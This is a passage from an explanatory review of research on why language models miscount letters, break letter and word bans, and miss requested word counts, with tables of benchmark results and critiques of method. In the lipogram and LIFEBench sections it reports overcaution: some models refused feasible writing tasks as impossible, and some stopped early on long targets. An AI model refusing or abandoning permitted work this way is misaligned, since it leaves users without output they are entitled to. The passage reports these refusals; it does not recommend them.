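Reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so the fairest comparison is between settings of a single model. With a low reasoning setting, o4-mini detected diagonal lines of five stones on a Gomoku board correctly 42% of the time. With a high setting, it was correct 97% of the time, but used about 13,000 tokens per problem on the Gomoku tasks, up from 2,000.

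More reasoning also gives a model more room for other things, such as counting and checking, so this doesn't isolate the benefit of visible letters. Testing Boman's third hypothesis would. One could compare a model's answers when a correct spelling, a slightly corrupted spelling, or irrelevant text of the same length is inserted before the answer.

More reasoning doesn't always help either. When Hou and colleagues controlled the reasoning length of a 7-billion-parameter model on DNA and protein sequences, performance peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell. Larni and colleagues found that, given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes less accurately with reasoning mode on (88.6%) than off (95.2%).

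### Where models hold letter information

Researchers can also look inside the models. A model first replaces each token number with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then revises these numbers, and the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to predict something, such as a word's last letter, from the numbers at one point along the way. If the probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, those numbers probably contain the information.

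A probe that appears to detect a token's letters might only be detecting its length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that a ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by comparing each probe with what they call the floor, the best guess from simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains in any order.

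Researchers tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters on a sentence unrelated to spelling: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In all 16, probes on the word's tokens beat the baseline for the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter. For the last letter, they beat it by 31 percentage points on average, and 73% of this advantage was already present in the embedding. Models therefore store some spelling information with their tokens, even when the prompt doesn't ask about spelling.

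How much they store is less clear. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) couldn't extract letters from token embeddings with a linear probe, the simplest kind and the one Acharya and colleagues used, so they needed a more powerful one. But they were trying to predict the letter at each position in a token, which is harder than predicting the first or last letter of a common word. Counting the r's in a token also requires more than knowing its first or last letter.

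Datta and colleagues trained probes at different points in Qwen2.5-3B to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. The probes were over 90% accurate on individual tokens in the early layers, and over 80% accurate at the last token of the word, where the model has combined its tokens. At the end of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. So the model seems to lose some information about the count between the word and the answer. These figures may be too high, because words with three e's tend to be long, so a probe could use length to guess the count, and the study had no baseline for comparison. Acharya and colleagues found that their counting probes beat the baseline only after they chose examples that removed such shortcuts.

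The last layers then make mistakes more likely. Datta and colleagues converted the numbers in each layer into next-token probabilities to see which answer the model favoured at that point. On questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the final layer raised the probability of its habitual answer, "1", by about 30% on average. Instruction-tuned versions and larger models of up to 9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

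Models can also represent the correct count but give a wrong answer in other kinds of counting. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models count how many times a word was repeated. Probes found the correct count at every layer after the embedding, but a component near the end of the model replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Switching off that component changed the answer, which is stronger evidence than a probe can give. In the list-counting study, probes recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly.

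Probes don't establish that models know the answer and merely fail to express it, because a probe is itself trained on labelled answers and can find patterns that the rest of the model doesn't use. No one has found a single faulty part to repair, either. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late component, and this change corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of error. In one Qwen test, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

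Model size may also matter more than Datta and colleagues suggest. Acharya and colleagues compared the neutral sentence with a direct question about the word. The question added information about the word's letters at the answer position in the later layers, and this effect was greater in larger models. The answer position held less information about the last letter than the word itself did in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. These results are for identifying letters, though, and counting them might not improve with size in the same way.

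### Putting the spelling into the input

Rabe and colleagues changed the embeddings so that a model doesn't have to learn how each token is spelled. Their *spelling bee embedding* of a token is the average of an ordinary learned embedding and a scaled sum of embeddings for the token's first 16 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and a plain English letter takes up one byte. Each byte's embedding also depends on its position in the token, so "tar" and "rat" have different sums.

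They trained models of about 40 million to 800 million parameters with and without this change, on the same data in the same order. The table shows how the largest models did on a small spelling test.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Spell a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

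The model with the new embeddings also counted three r's in "strawberry", while the ordinary one counted two. Accuracy on letter counting more than doubled, so missing spelling information was part of the problem. But the new model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, even though every letter was available in its input. On the last task, both models wrote the word forwards instead of backwards.

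The change adds almost no computation, and Rabe and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model would need about 8% more computation to predict general text equally well. Most of that benefit doesn't seem to come from correct spelling. When they gave each token the spelling of a random other token, the model kept about three quarters of the improvement in test loss (2.901 with random spellings, 2.897 with correct ones and 2.912 with ordinary embeddings). Nobody has shown that any of these gains persist in models of the size people normally use.

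A more radical remedy is to drop tokens and have the model read and write bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares five pairs of byte-level and token-based models on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter editing. The byte-level models scored at least 99% on all five basic letter tasks. The token-based models scored 67% to 79% on telling whether a word contains a letter, 24% to 41% on deleting a letter, 17% to 32% on inserting or substituting one, and 3% to 18% on swapping two.

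These large differences are the best evidence that tokenization causes mistakes about letters. They also show why the weak correlations with token count don't rule out that explanation, since tokenization can make all words harder to edit without making three-token words much harder than two-token words.

*Bolmo* (2025) complicates this. When Olmo 3, a token-based model, was converted to bytes, its CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But the original model reached 72.9 with further training on the same data, while still using tokens. About 0.04% of that data was practice on CUTE-style tasks with other words. So roughly 16 of the 22 points came from further training, and 6 from the switch to bytes. Without the practice tasks, the byte-level models didn't pick up character-level knowledge in the short training period, although they might have with longer training.

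One possible reason is that a converted model keeps much of what it learned from tokens. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed text to ordinary token-based models one character at a time. The models rebuilt many of the usual tokens internally, and removing these from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy. Splitting up the input therefore doesn't automatically make a model work letter by letter. However, the questions tested science and common sense, where rebuilding words helps. Applying the same method to letter counting would test Boman's first hypothesis directly.

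The main drawback of using bytes is longer sequences. Larni and colleagues measured 3.17 characters per token for English words, so a byte-level model has to process about three times as many units for the same word. Some designs save computation by grouping bytes inside the model, but this may lose part of the benefit. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that the model working on bytes throughout was the best at letter tasks, and that designs with more character-level layers generally did better. No design was clearly best on general benchmarks, so the extra computation mainly improves spelling.

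### Which part of the explanation survives?

Tokenization makes spelling harder to learn and use. The effect is clearest when a model has to edit letters or find their positions without spelling the word out first. On those tasks, byte-level models can be nearly perfect where token-based models mostly fail. Long tokens also seem to make letters harder to locate.

The claim that models miscount *because* tokenization hides letters from them is much less convincing. Models store some information about spelling, their counting errors barely correlate with the number of tokens, and they also miscount list items, which tokenization doesn't hide. I read the evidence as suggesting that counting can fail in at least two steps, recalling the letters and then counting them correctly, and that tokenization mainly affects recall.

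The "strawberry" question has become a poor test of either. Rabe and colleagues report signs that developers have trained recent models on it. In November 2025, they found that leading chatbots answered it correctly but could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

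## Can models avoid a banned word or letter?

To write without a given letter, a model has to consider the spelling of every word it chooses, whereas counting the r's in "strawberry" involves only one word.

The best-known lipogram in English is *Gadsby*, a novel of over 50,000 words that Ernest Vincent Wright published in 1939. It avoids the letter e, which makes up about 12% of the letters in ordinary English. Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report in *Gatsby without the 'E'* that Wright tied down the e key on his typewriter, but a few e's still slipped through.

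### Rewriting *The Great Gatsby*

A decoder can block every token that contains an e, roughly as Wright blocked the letter on his typewriter. Balasubramanian and colleagues used this method with three fairly small models, T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, in which 37.5% of the words contain an e. Llama 3 also had extra training on paraphrases. It wrote ten versions of each paragraph, and a program picked the one closest in meaning to the original.

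For comparison, the researchers tried two crude methods (deleting every e, and replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary database) and simply asked GPT-4o to avoid the letter.

To measure closeness in meaning, they had a separate model turn each paragraph into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical paragraphs score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

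| Method | Words with an e | Similarity to the original | Grammar mistakes per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original novel | 37.5% | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Delete every e | 0% | 0.61 | 29.26 |
| Swap in synonyms | 0% | 0.67 | 24.85 |
| T5, tokens blocked | 0% | 0.69 | 10.39 |
| Llama 2, tokens blocked | 0% | 0.65 | 16.40 |
| Llama 3, tokens blocked | 0% | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 5.9% | 0.74 | 1.62 |

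GPT-4o stayed closest to the original and removed most of the e's, but about one word in 17 still had one. Its version of the novel's first sentence has three, in "time", "imparted" and "over". Llama 3's version has none, but it leaves out the point of the sentence, which is that the narrator still thinks about his father's advice. In it, the father only has "a lot of wisdom to pass on to his son".

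The similarity scores are a rough guide at best. Deleting every e produces text like "my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars", which still scores 0.61. Llama 3's score also benefits from selection, because the program chose among its ten versions using the same kind of measure.

It's also unclear how much each step contributed. The published paper reports that similarity falls from 0.69 to 0.42 without beam search and choosing among several versions, but a longer preprint by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives 0.68 without them.

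The preprint also describes two practical problems. When the prompt asked for a text "without using the letter e", models often deleted the letter and kept the rest of the word. Asking them to avoid *words containing* the letter worked better. Names were also inconsistent because the models rewrote one paragraph at a time. "Miss Baker" could become "Miss Bakar" on one page and "Miss Baking" on another. The researchers solved this by choosing fixed replacements in advance.

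### How much meaning does each letter carry?

Balasubramanian and colleagues then rewrote the first 200 paragraphs without each letter of the alphabet in turn, and without various groups of letters. Banning any one of the 16 rarest letters, the most common of which is u (3.6% of letters), made little difference to the similarity score. Banning more common letters lowered the score steadily. They call this decline exponential in the paper's introduction, but in the results section they describe a straight line that continues until the ban covers about 40% of all letters in ordinary text. Past that point, the output bears almost no relation to the original.

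Single vowels were no harder to avoid than consonants of similar frequency, so what matters is mainly how many words a ban rules out.

Banning even one letter can cause a severe loss of meaning. Early in the novel, the narrator's father tells him to remember, before criticizing anyone, that other people haven't had his advantages. The version without the letter b keeps this advice almost word for word. In the version without e, the narrator gives the advice instead, telling his listener to consider that "you had not had as much luck as you had". The speaker and listener may have changed places because "he" and "me" both contain an e.

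### Slips, refusals and restated rules

Most lipogram requests don't ban e. In Vasileva's test, the ordinary letter bans cover letters ranked 5th to 15th by frequency. Models obeyed these bans 47% of the time when the ban was the only rule and 45% when the prompt had at least eight rules, so extra rules made little difference. Bans on a single word remained much easier, and models obeyed them 87% of the time with at least eight rules.

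Vasileva sorted the 5,267 lipogram failures by cause. In a genuine slip, the model tried to follow the rule but used the letter by mistake. In a refusal, it explained that the task was impossible, and the explanation contained the letter. In a restatement, it announced the rule before or while following it, with a phrase such as "no letter 'k'". The table also shows how far into the text the first genuine slip typically appeared.

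| Model | Failures | Genuine slips | Refusals | Restatements | Median position of first slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 76 | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 156 | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 56 | 3 | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 288 | 235 | 1 | 52 | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 409 | 409 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
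| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 427 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 | 44% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 456 | 394 | 0 | 46 | 3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 465 | 455 | 10 | 0 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 485 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 3 | 30 | 1% |

(Another 46 failures, mostly from DeepSeek and Kimi, had to do with capital letters.)

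GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B had about the same number of failures, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2 refused in 90% of its failures and made 50 actual slips, while all of Llama's failures were slips. GPT-5.5 made eight slips. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than the 70-billion-parameter one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

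The sorting is approximate, and some restatements may still be counted as genuine slips. Vasileva's first classifier found only 8 restatements, a broader one found 114, and the final table lists 210. DeepSeek and Kimi also often left out the answer tags, which exposed their working notes to the verifier. This may be why their first slips come so early.

In 70.6% of the genuine failures, the first slip is in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva concludes that models either hit the forbidden letter almost immediately or avoid it altogether. However, first slips would tend to come early even if the risk were the same throughout. If a text contains m slips at random places, the chance that at least one is in the first fifth is:

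1 − 0.8^m

This gives 20% for one slip, 67% for five and 74% for six. So texts with five or six slips each would produce Vasileva's figure even if the opening were no harder than the rest. The models with few genuine slips fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 Pro's first slip typically came 44% of the way through, close to the halfway point where a single slip at a random place would fall on average.

### Playing Taboo

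In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess without using the forbidden words on the card. This tests whether a description is still useful without the obvious words. *Don't Say It!* tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on the game using 194 cards from an Italian edition. OpenAI's model played with its reasoning mode on and off. Descriptions could have up to 30 words, and the ban also covered words with the same root as a forbidden one.

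They compared four ways of enforcing the ban. One stated it in the prompt. Another blocked an average of 469 tokens per card in advance. A third checked each completed word and, if it was forbidden, made the model go back and choose a different token.

The fourth method, which they tried only on Gemma, changed the model's internal numbers. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into *features*, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. For each forbidden word, the researchers had Gemma read the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and noted which feature responded most strongly. While Gemma wrote its description, they then adjusted the numbers h at one late layer:

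h′ = h + α · |h| · d

Here d is the average direction of the chosen features, and α sets the size of the push and directs it away from them. Gemma's prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

The table shows how many descriptions avoided the forbidden words, their relatives and the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
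| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked when complete | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Features steered | 55.7% | – | – |

When the ban was only in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b broke it far less often with reasoning on. The share of its descriptions containing a forbidden word fell from 16.0% to 1.0%, and the share containing only a related form fell from 8.7% to 0.5%. The paper's text says that only related forms remained with reasoning on, but its table contradicts this. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers discouraged repetition only in the reasoning setting.

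People show a similar pattern. When eight volunteers described cards, 82.1% of their spontaneous descriptions followed the rules, compared with 97.5% when they had time to think.

The two decoding methods nearly eliminated forbidden words, but gpt-oss-20b still failed fairly often because it used the target word. The researchers had not told models to avoid that word because they wanted to see what would happen. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b used it in 17.5% of descriptions under either decoding method, but in 3.1% when the ban on forbidden words was in the prompt. Blocking one set of words can evidently lead a model to use another word that gives away the answer.

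Steering the model's features worked much less well than stating the ban, and Gemma still used a forbidden word in 31.4% of its steered descriptions. A feature that responds to a word when the model reads it doesn't necessarily control whether the model writes it. Steering also disrupted the language. Of the steered descriptions that people saw, 45% drifted out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish. This drift may have helped compliance, since the ban covered only Italian words.

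### Could anyone guess the word?

The volunteers guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written with the two decoding methods, 31% of the steered ones and 23% of those written with the ban in the prompt. The researchers think that putting the ban in the prompt makes the descriptions too cautious to convey much, while blocking a token leads the model to a more precise paraphrase.

That might be right, but the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, and the gap between 24 and 15 could easily be chance. Some of the decoding methods' advantage may also come from leaked targets, because a description that contains the answer makes it easy to guess.

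The gap between models and people is bigger. Volunteers guessed 95% of the words that other volunteers described spontaneously and 85% of those described after some thought. Model descriptions often followed the rules but were useless as clues. Gemma described semolina as a small drop of salty liquid, like a tear, and gpt-oss-20b described carpentry when the word was "carpenter". Reasoning didn't fix this. When Gemma guessed, the target was among its ten most likely words for 16.5% of gpt-oss-20b's prompted descriptions with reasoning on and 18.6% with reasoning off.

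### Does naming a forbidden word make it likelier?

Prompts usually have to name the words they ban. The Taboo results suggest that this helps overall, although naming a word could also make the model more likely to use it. Gemma used a forbidden word in 52.1% of its descriptions without a ban and in 2.6% when the prompt listed the words. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off, the rate fell from 55.2% to 16.0%.

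But a description would naturally include these words, so a ban could prevent many uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at cases where a model used a word despite an instruction not to, and compared the word's probability with and without that instruction. In 39.9% of these failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough to prevent the word. In 32.9%, it lowered the probability by less than that or not at all. In the remaining 27%, naming the word made it more probable.

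Most failures therefore happened because the ban was too weak, and a minority because it backfired. When the context gave the model little reason to use the word, failures were rare but typically came from backfiring, which implies that banning a word the model was unlikely to use can do more harm than good. The researchers suggest banning a category ("Do not mention any cities") or describing the word without naming it. Banning a category rules out much more than the user wanted, and describing the word relies on the model working out which word is meant.

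*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) studies the same kind of rebound, and takes its title from the observation that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. It measures probabilities rather than written responses, and only for English words that are a single token. A forbidden word can become more probable and still never appear, so these measurements are weak evidence of how often users would see the problem.

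### Banned words and banned punctuation

A model may follow a ban on words but break a ban on punctuation in the same prompt. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they built on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Lita chatted in Japanese with nine of their colleagues for about a month. In early trials, it kept writing poetically even when instructed not to, so the researchers added a list of banned expressions with examples.

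The listed expressions then appeared in only about 1% of Lita's messages, compared with 17.4% of the notes the same model wrote about itself, where the ban didn't apply. Some of this difference may come from the kind of writing, since private notes tend to be more reflective than chat. The prompt also banned ellipses, but 13.0% of Lita's replies contained one. It's unknown how often Lita would have used ellipses without the ban, so the ban may have failed completely or removed most of them.

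The list also did little to change the style. Lita used words for sounds and other sensations, which weren't on the list, about twice as often as the participants did in the same amount of text. Banning a few words to avoid a model's style may therefore produce the same style in other words.

Punctuation isn't always harder to avoid, though. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a ban to 40 ordinary questions and measured how often two small models followed it.

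| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Colons | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| Semicolons | 100% | 83.3% |
| The word "the" | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| "However", "therefore" and three similar words | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Llama did badly at avoiding colons because it often writes headings such as "Step 1:". Yet it complied with a ban on both commas and colons 98.3% of the time, probably because banning commas led it to drop its usual layout, including these headings.

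### What obedience costs

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that models gave much shorter and less informative answers when asked to avoid a common word or a punctuation mark such as the comma. Qwen 2.5 7B explained how vaccines work in 402 words and seven numbered steps, but wrote only a single paragraph of 55 words when told not to use "the".

They tested seven instruction-tuned models with eight bans: the five in the table above, a ban on lists, and two combinations. A judge model, GPT-4o, saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Ratings fell for every model, by 17% for Mistral 7B, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31% for GPT-4o-mini, 35% for Llama 3.3 70B, 38% for both OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, and 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The 14% in the paper's headline range of 14% to 48% comes from a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. In Llama and Mistral,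 banning "the" hurt answers about as much as banning commas, even though "the" has nothing to do with layout.

For three of the models, the researchers looked more closely at what was lost and why.

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in comprehensiveness, GPT-4o as judge | −17% | −26% | −48% |
| Change in comprehensiveness, human raters | −17% | −27% | −47% |
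| Claims from the original answer that remain | 54% | 57% | 38% |
| Length kept when the ban is in the question | 52% | 49% | 13% |
| Length kept when the model answers first and then rewrites | 91% | 96% | 59% |
| Change in comprehensiveness, base model | −11% | −8% | +7% |

Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was which. Their ratings closely match the judge model's, so the loss isn't caused only by automatic judging. They marked the restricted answers down more for information than for style. But they also rated these answers as less concise, even though they were usually much shorter, which suggests that a general preference for the fuller answer affected all their scores.

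The claim count is weaker evidence. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims in each unrestricted answer and checked whether the restricted answer also made them. On average, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the claims. However, two answers to the same question will differ even without a ban, and the count excludes new claims. Llama's answers without "the" were half as long as the originals and kept 60% of the claims, while its answers without lists were 93% as long but kept only 59%. Much of the apparent loss could therefore be ordinary variation between answers.

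How much the loss matters also depends on what the user wants. When the judge rated Llama's answers individually, the bans lowered its scores by only 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge compared them in pairs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take this gap as a warning that ordinary evaluations miss the damage. The gap also means that many of the short answers were good, but less thorough than they could have been.

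### Can the models not do it, or do they just not try?

If a model can write a full answer without commas, its short answers don't reflect a limit on its ability. The researchers tested this on ten questions by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to rewrite the answer under the ban. Llama and Mistral kept over 90% of the original length. Qwen rose from 16% to 79% with "the" banned but reached only 40% with commas banned, so it may have real difficulty avoiding commas.

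The researchers call the short answers a planning failure. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked, and this may explain part of the recovery. Either way, having the model answer first and then rewrite is a useful workaround for anyone who needs a long text without a common word.

They blame instruction tuning, which they think teaches models a few standard layouts for good answers. When a ban rules those layouts out, the model gives a minimal answer. Their main evidence is that base models lost little on average. A request to skip openers like "Certainly!" cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113, though it placed no limit on the rest. Qwen may have responded as if the request were to be brief.

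The average in the base-model comparison hides the effect of banning "the", which cut comprehensiveness by 23% in the Llama base model and 24% in the Mistral one. The instruction-tuned versions lost 24% and 20%, so instruction tuning made almost no difference to the effect of this ban in those two models. A base model may also ignore the ban, in which case its comprehensiveness has no reason to fall. The published compliance rates are for instruction-tuned models, so they don't show whether this happened.

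The researchers also gave each model 40 questions in three versions (no ban, no commas and no "the") and trained a linear probe to predict the length of the answer from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. For five instruction-tuned models, the probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length. For two base models, they did worse than always guessing the average length.

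The researchers conclude that the model settles on a short answer before it starts to write. But the probe could get much of this accuracy just by detecting whether the prompt contains a ban. If Qwen's answers shrink to 13% of their length whenever there's a ban, detecting the ban is enough to predict length well. The same reasoning explains why the probes worked best on the models that lost the most. A better test would be to predict length among prompts that all contain the same ban.

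All seven models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, and the closer analysis covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B. But newer models were trained differently, and many can remove forbidden words from a draft in their working notes.

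## Why do models miss a requested word count?

To write exactly 200 words, a model has to track the length of its text, plan content that fits, and stop at the right point. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured these skills separately in models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

When Yuan and colleagues asked models for an outline with a word budget for each part, the budgets added up to the target almost perfectly. Models were much worse at counting. To test this, the researchers had them copy out a text and insert a running word count, either after every word or less often. Models made more mistakes when they wrote the count less often, and they did badly when they had to state the total without any running count. The researchers conclude that counting contributes the most to missed targets and planning the least.

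The planning test was easy, though, because it only checked the sum: a plan that gave 40 words to a topic needing 100 would pass. The ranking also assumes that errors add up, since it divides a model's total error in proportion to its error on each skill. But a miscount could cancel out a badly timed ending.

Frequent running counts helped models count, but they also disrupted the writing and made models stop too early.

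### Words and tokens

Models write tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies, so a model can't work out its word count just from the number of tokens it has written.

Models mostly do no better when the target is in tokens, which suggests that this mismatch isn't the main problem. Yuan and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when numbering tokens than when numbering words. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models for exact numbers of tokens between 32 and 1,024. The outputs were off by 66% to 135% on average, depending on the model. One likely reason is that people often write about word counts but hardly ever about token counts, so models get little practice with the latter.

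Results for small models are more mixed. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for summaries of 100 to 400 tokens or words. Llama 3.1 8B missed by an average of 109 tokens when the target was in tokens and 33 words when it was in words. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52 tokens and 61 words.

### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 26 models control length. It combines 360 writing tasks with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of rule (exactly, at most and at least), which makes 10,800 prompts. Half are in Chinese, where the benchmark counts characters instead of words.

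The *length deviation* (LD) is the relative error:

LD = (actual length − target length) / target length

The *length score* (LS) for an exact target converts this into a number from 0 to 100:

- LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short
- LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

If a model is asked for 200 words and writes 160, the deviation is −0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−1), or about 37. If it writes 240, the deviation is +0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−0.4), or about 67. The formula penalizes long texts less because a user can cut them. A score of 60 corresponds to a text about 10% too short or 26% too long.

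On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode with 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. Limits were much easier, and 19 models scored above 90 when the rule was "at most".

Scores depended heavily on the requested length. For targets of up to 128 words, o3-mini scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70, but Gemini's score fell from 81 to 37. From 4,096 words on, no model consistently scored above 40.

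Some of this collapse comes from models avoiding the task rather than miscounting. At 8,192 words, they refused, stopped early or otherwise avoided it in more than 10% of cases on average. Training on long texts also helped at this length, where two LongWriter models trained this way beat the models they came from by 22 and 32 points. But the Llama version scored lower than its original overall, across all lengths (31.9 against 38.1), so it had learned to write more without getting better at hitting targets.

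The researchers also asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if the developer's stated maximum was lower. Even in the longest tenth of each model's outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped far below their stated maximum, so a hard output limit doesn't explain why they fell short.

Longer inputs also lowered the scores of 21 of the 26 models when they had to continue a text. This may be why summaries were the hardest task for 19 models.

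### Does reasoning help?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that reasoning models control length best. In the case they examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft in its notes, counted the words and revised. This helped somewhat with short texts but not long ones.

Comparing the same models with reasoning off and on gives a less clear result. The table combines results from LIFEBench and from the token-based version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues made from it. Scores from the two tests aren't comparable, and the deviations don't show whether responses were too long or too short.

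| Model | Target in | Score, off | Score, on | Deviation, off | Deviation, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | words | 55.4 | 61.3 | 30% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | words | 48.4 | 44.0 | 36% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | words | 57.6 | 57.8 | 19% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | words | 52.1 | 57.7 | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | tokens | 37.4 | 47.8 | 135% | 131% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | tokens | 34.1 | 51.3 | 105% | 124% |
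| Claude Opus 4.6 | tokens | 35.5 | 53.2 | 66% | 87% |

Among the 2025 models, reasoning made little difference on average, and its apparent advantage came mostly from o3-mini. The 2026 models' scores rose by 10 to 18 points, but the average deviation also rose for every model except GPT-5.4. Both can rise together because the score can't fall below zero, whereas the deviation has no upper limit. A model that hits more targets but badly overshoots a few can therefore have a higher score and a larger average deviation.

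### Newer models and short targets

Models also miss targets that are easy to count by hand. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, complied 49.5% of the time. They missed by only 0.71 words on average, and six of them stayed within a range of 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time.

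The position of the number in the request mattered a lot. Nine models complied with "Answer using exactly N words" 54.9% of the time, but with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7% of the time. Both requests require the same counting, so an inability to count can't fully explain the failures.

The available evidence on the models of autumn 2026 concerns an upper limit. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, capped briefs at 3,000 words. Claude Fable 5.1 hit the cap in 39 of 50 briefs, Claude Opus 5 in 27 of 30 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, while GPT-6 Astra never did in 50. (Fable and Astra have each had a newer release since.) GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 2,333 words, compared with 7,084 without a cap. Leaving such a wide margin is a sensible way to obey a limit, but it doesn't require an accurate count and wouldn't work for an exact target.

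### Can a model tell how long its text is?

In one LIFEBench experiment, models stated the word count at the end of each text. When they overshot a short target, they usually reported too few words, and when they fell short of a long one, they reported too many. LIFEBench interprets this as a lack of length awareness.

But a model would make the same errors if it just reported a number close to the target. GLM-4-9B-Chat did almost exactly that, reporting the requested length even when its text was far from that length. Its reports therefore don't show whether it had its own estimate of the length.

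Xiao and colleagues fed 1,000 summaries back to the models that had written them and asked how long each one was. The estimates got worse as the texts got longer. Qwen3 models also controlled length better where they estimated it better. This fits the idea that models miss length targets because they track length poorly, although longer texts could independently make both estimating and controlling length harder.

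### Teaching a model to count its own text

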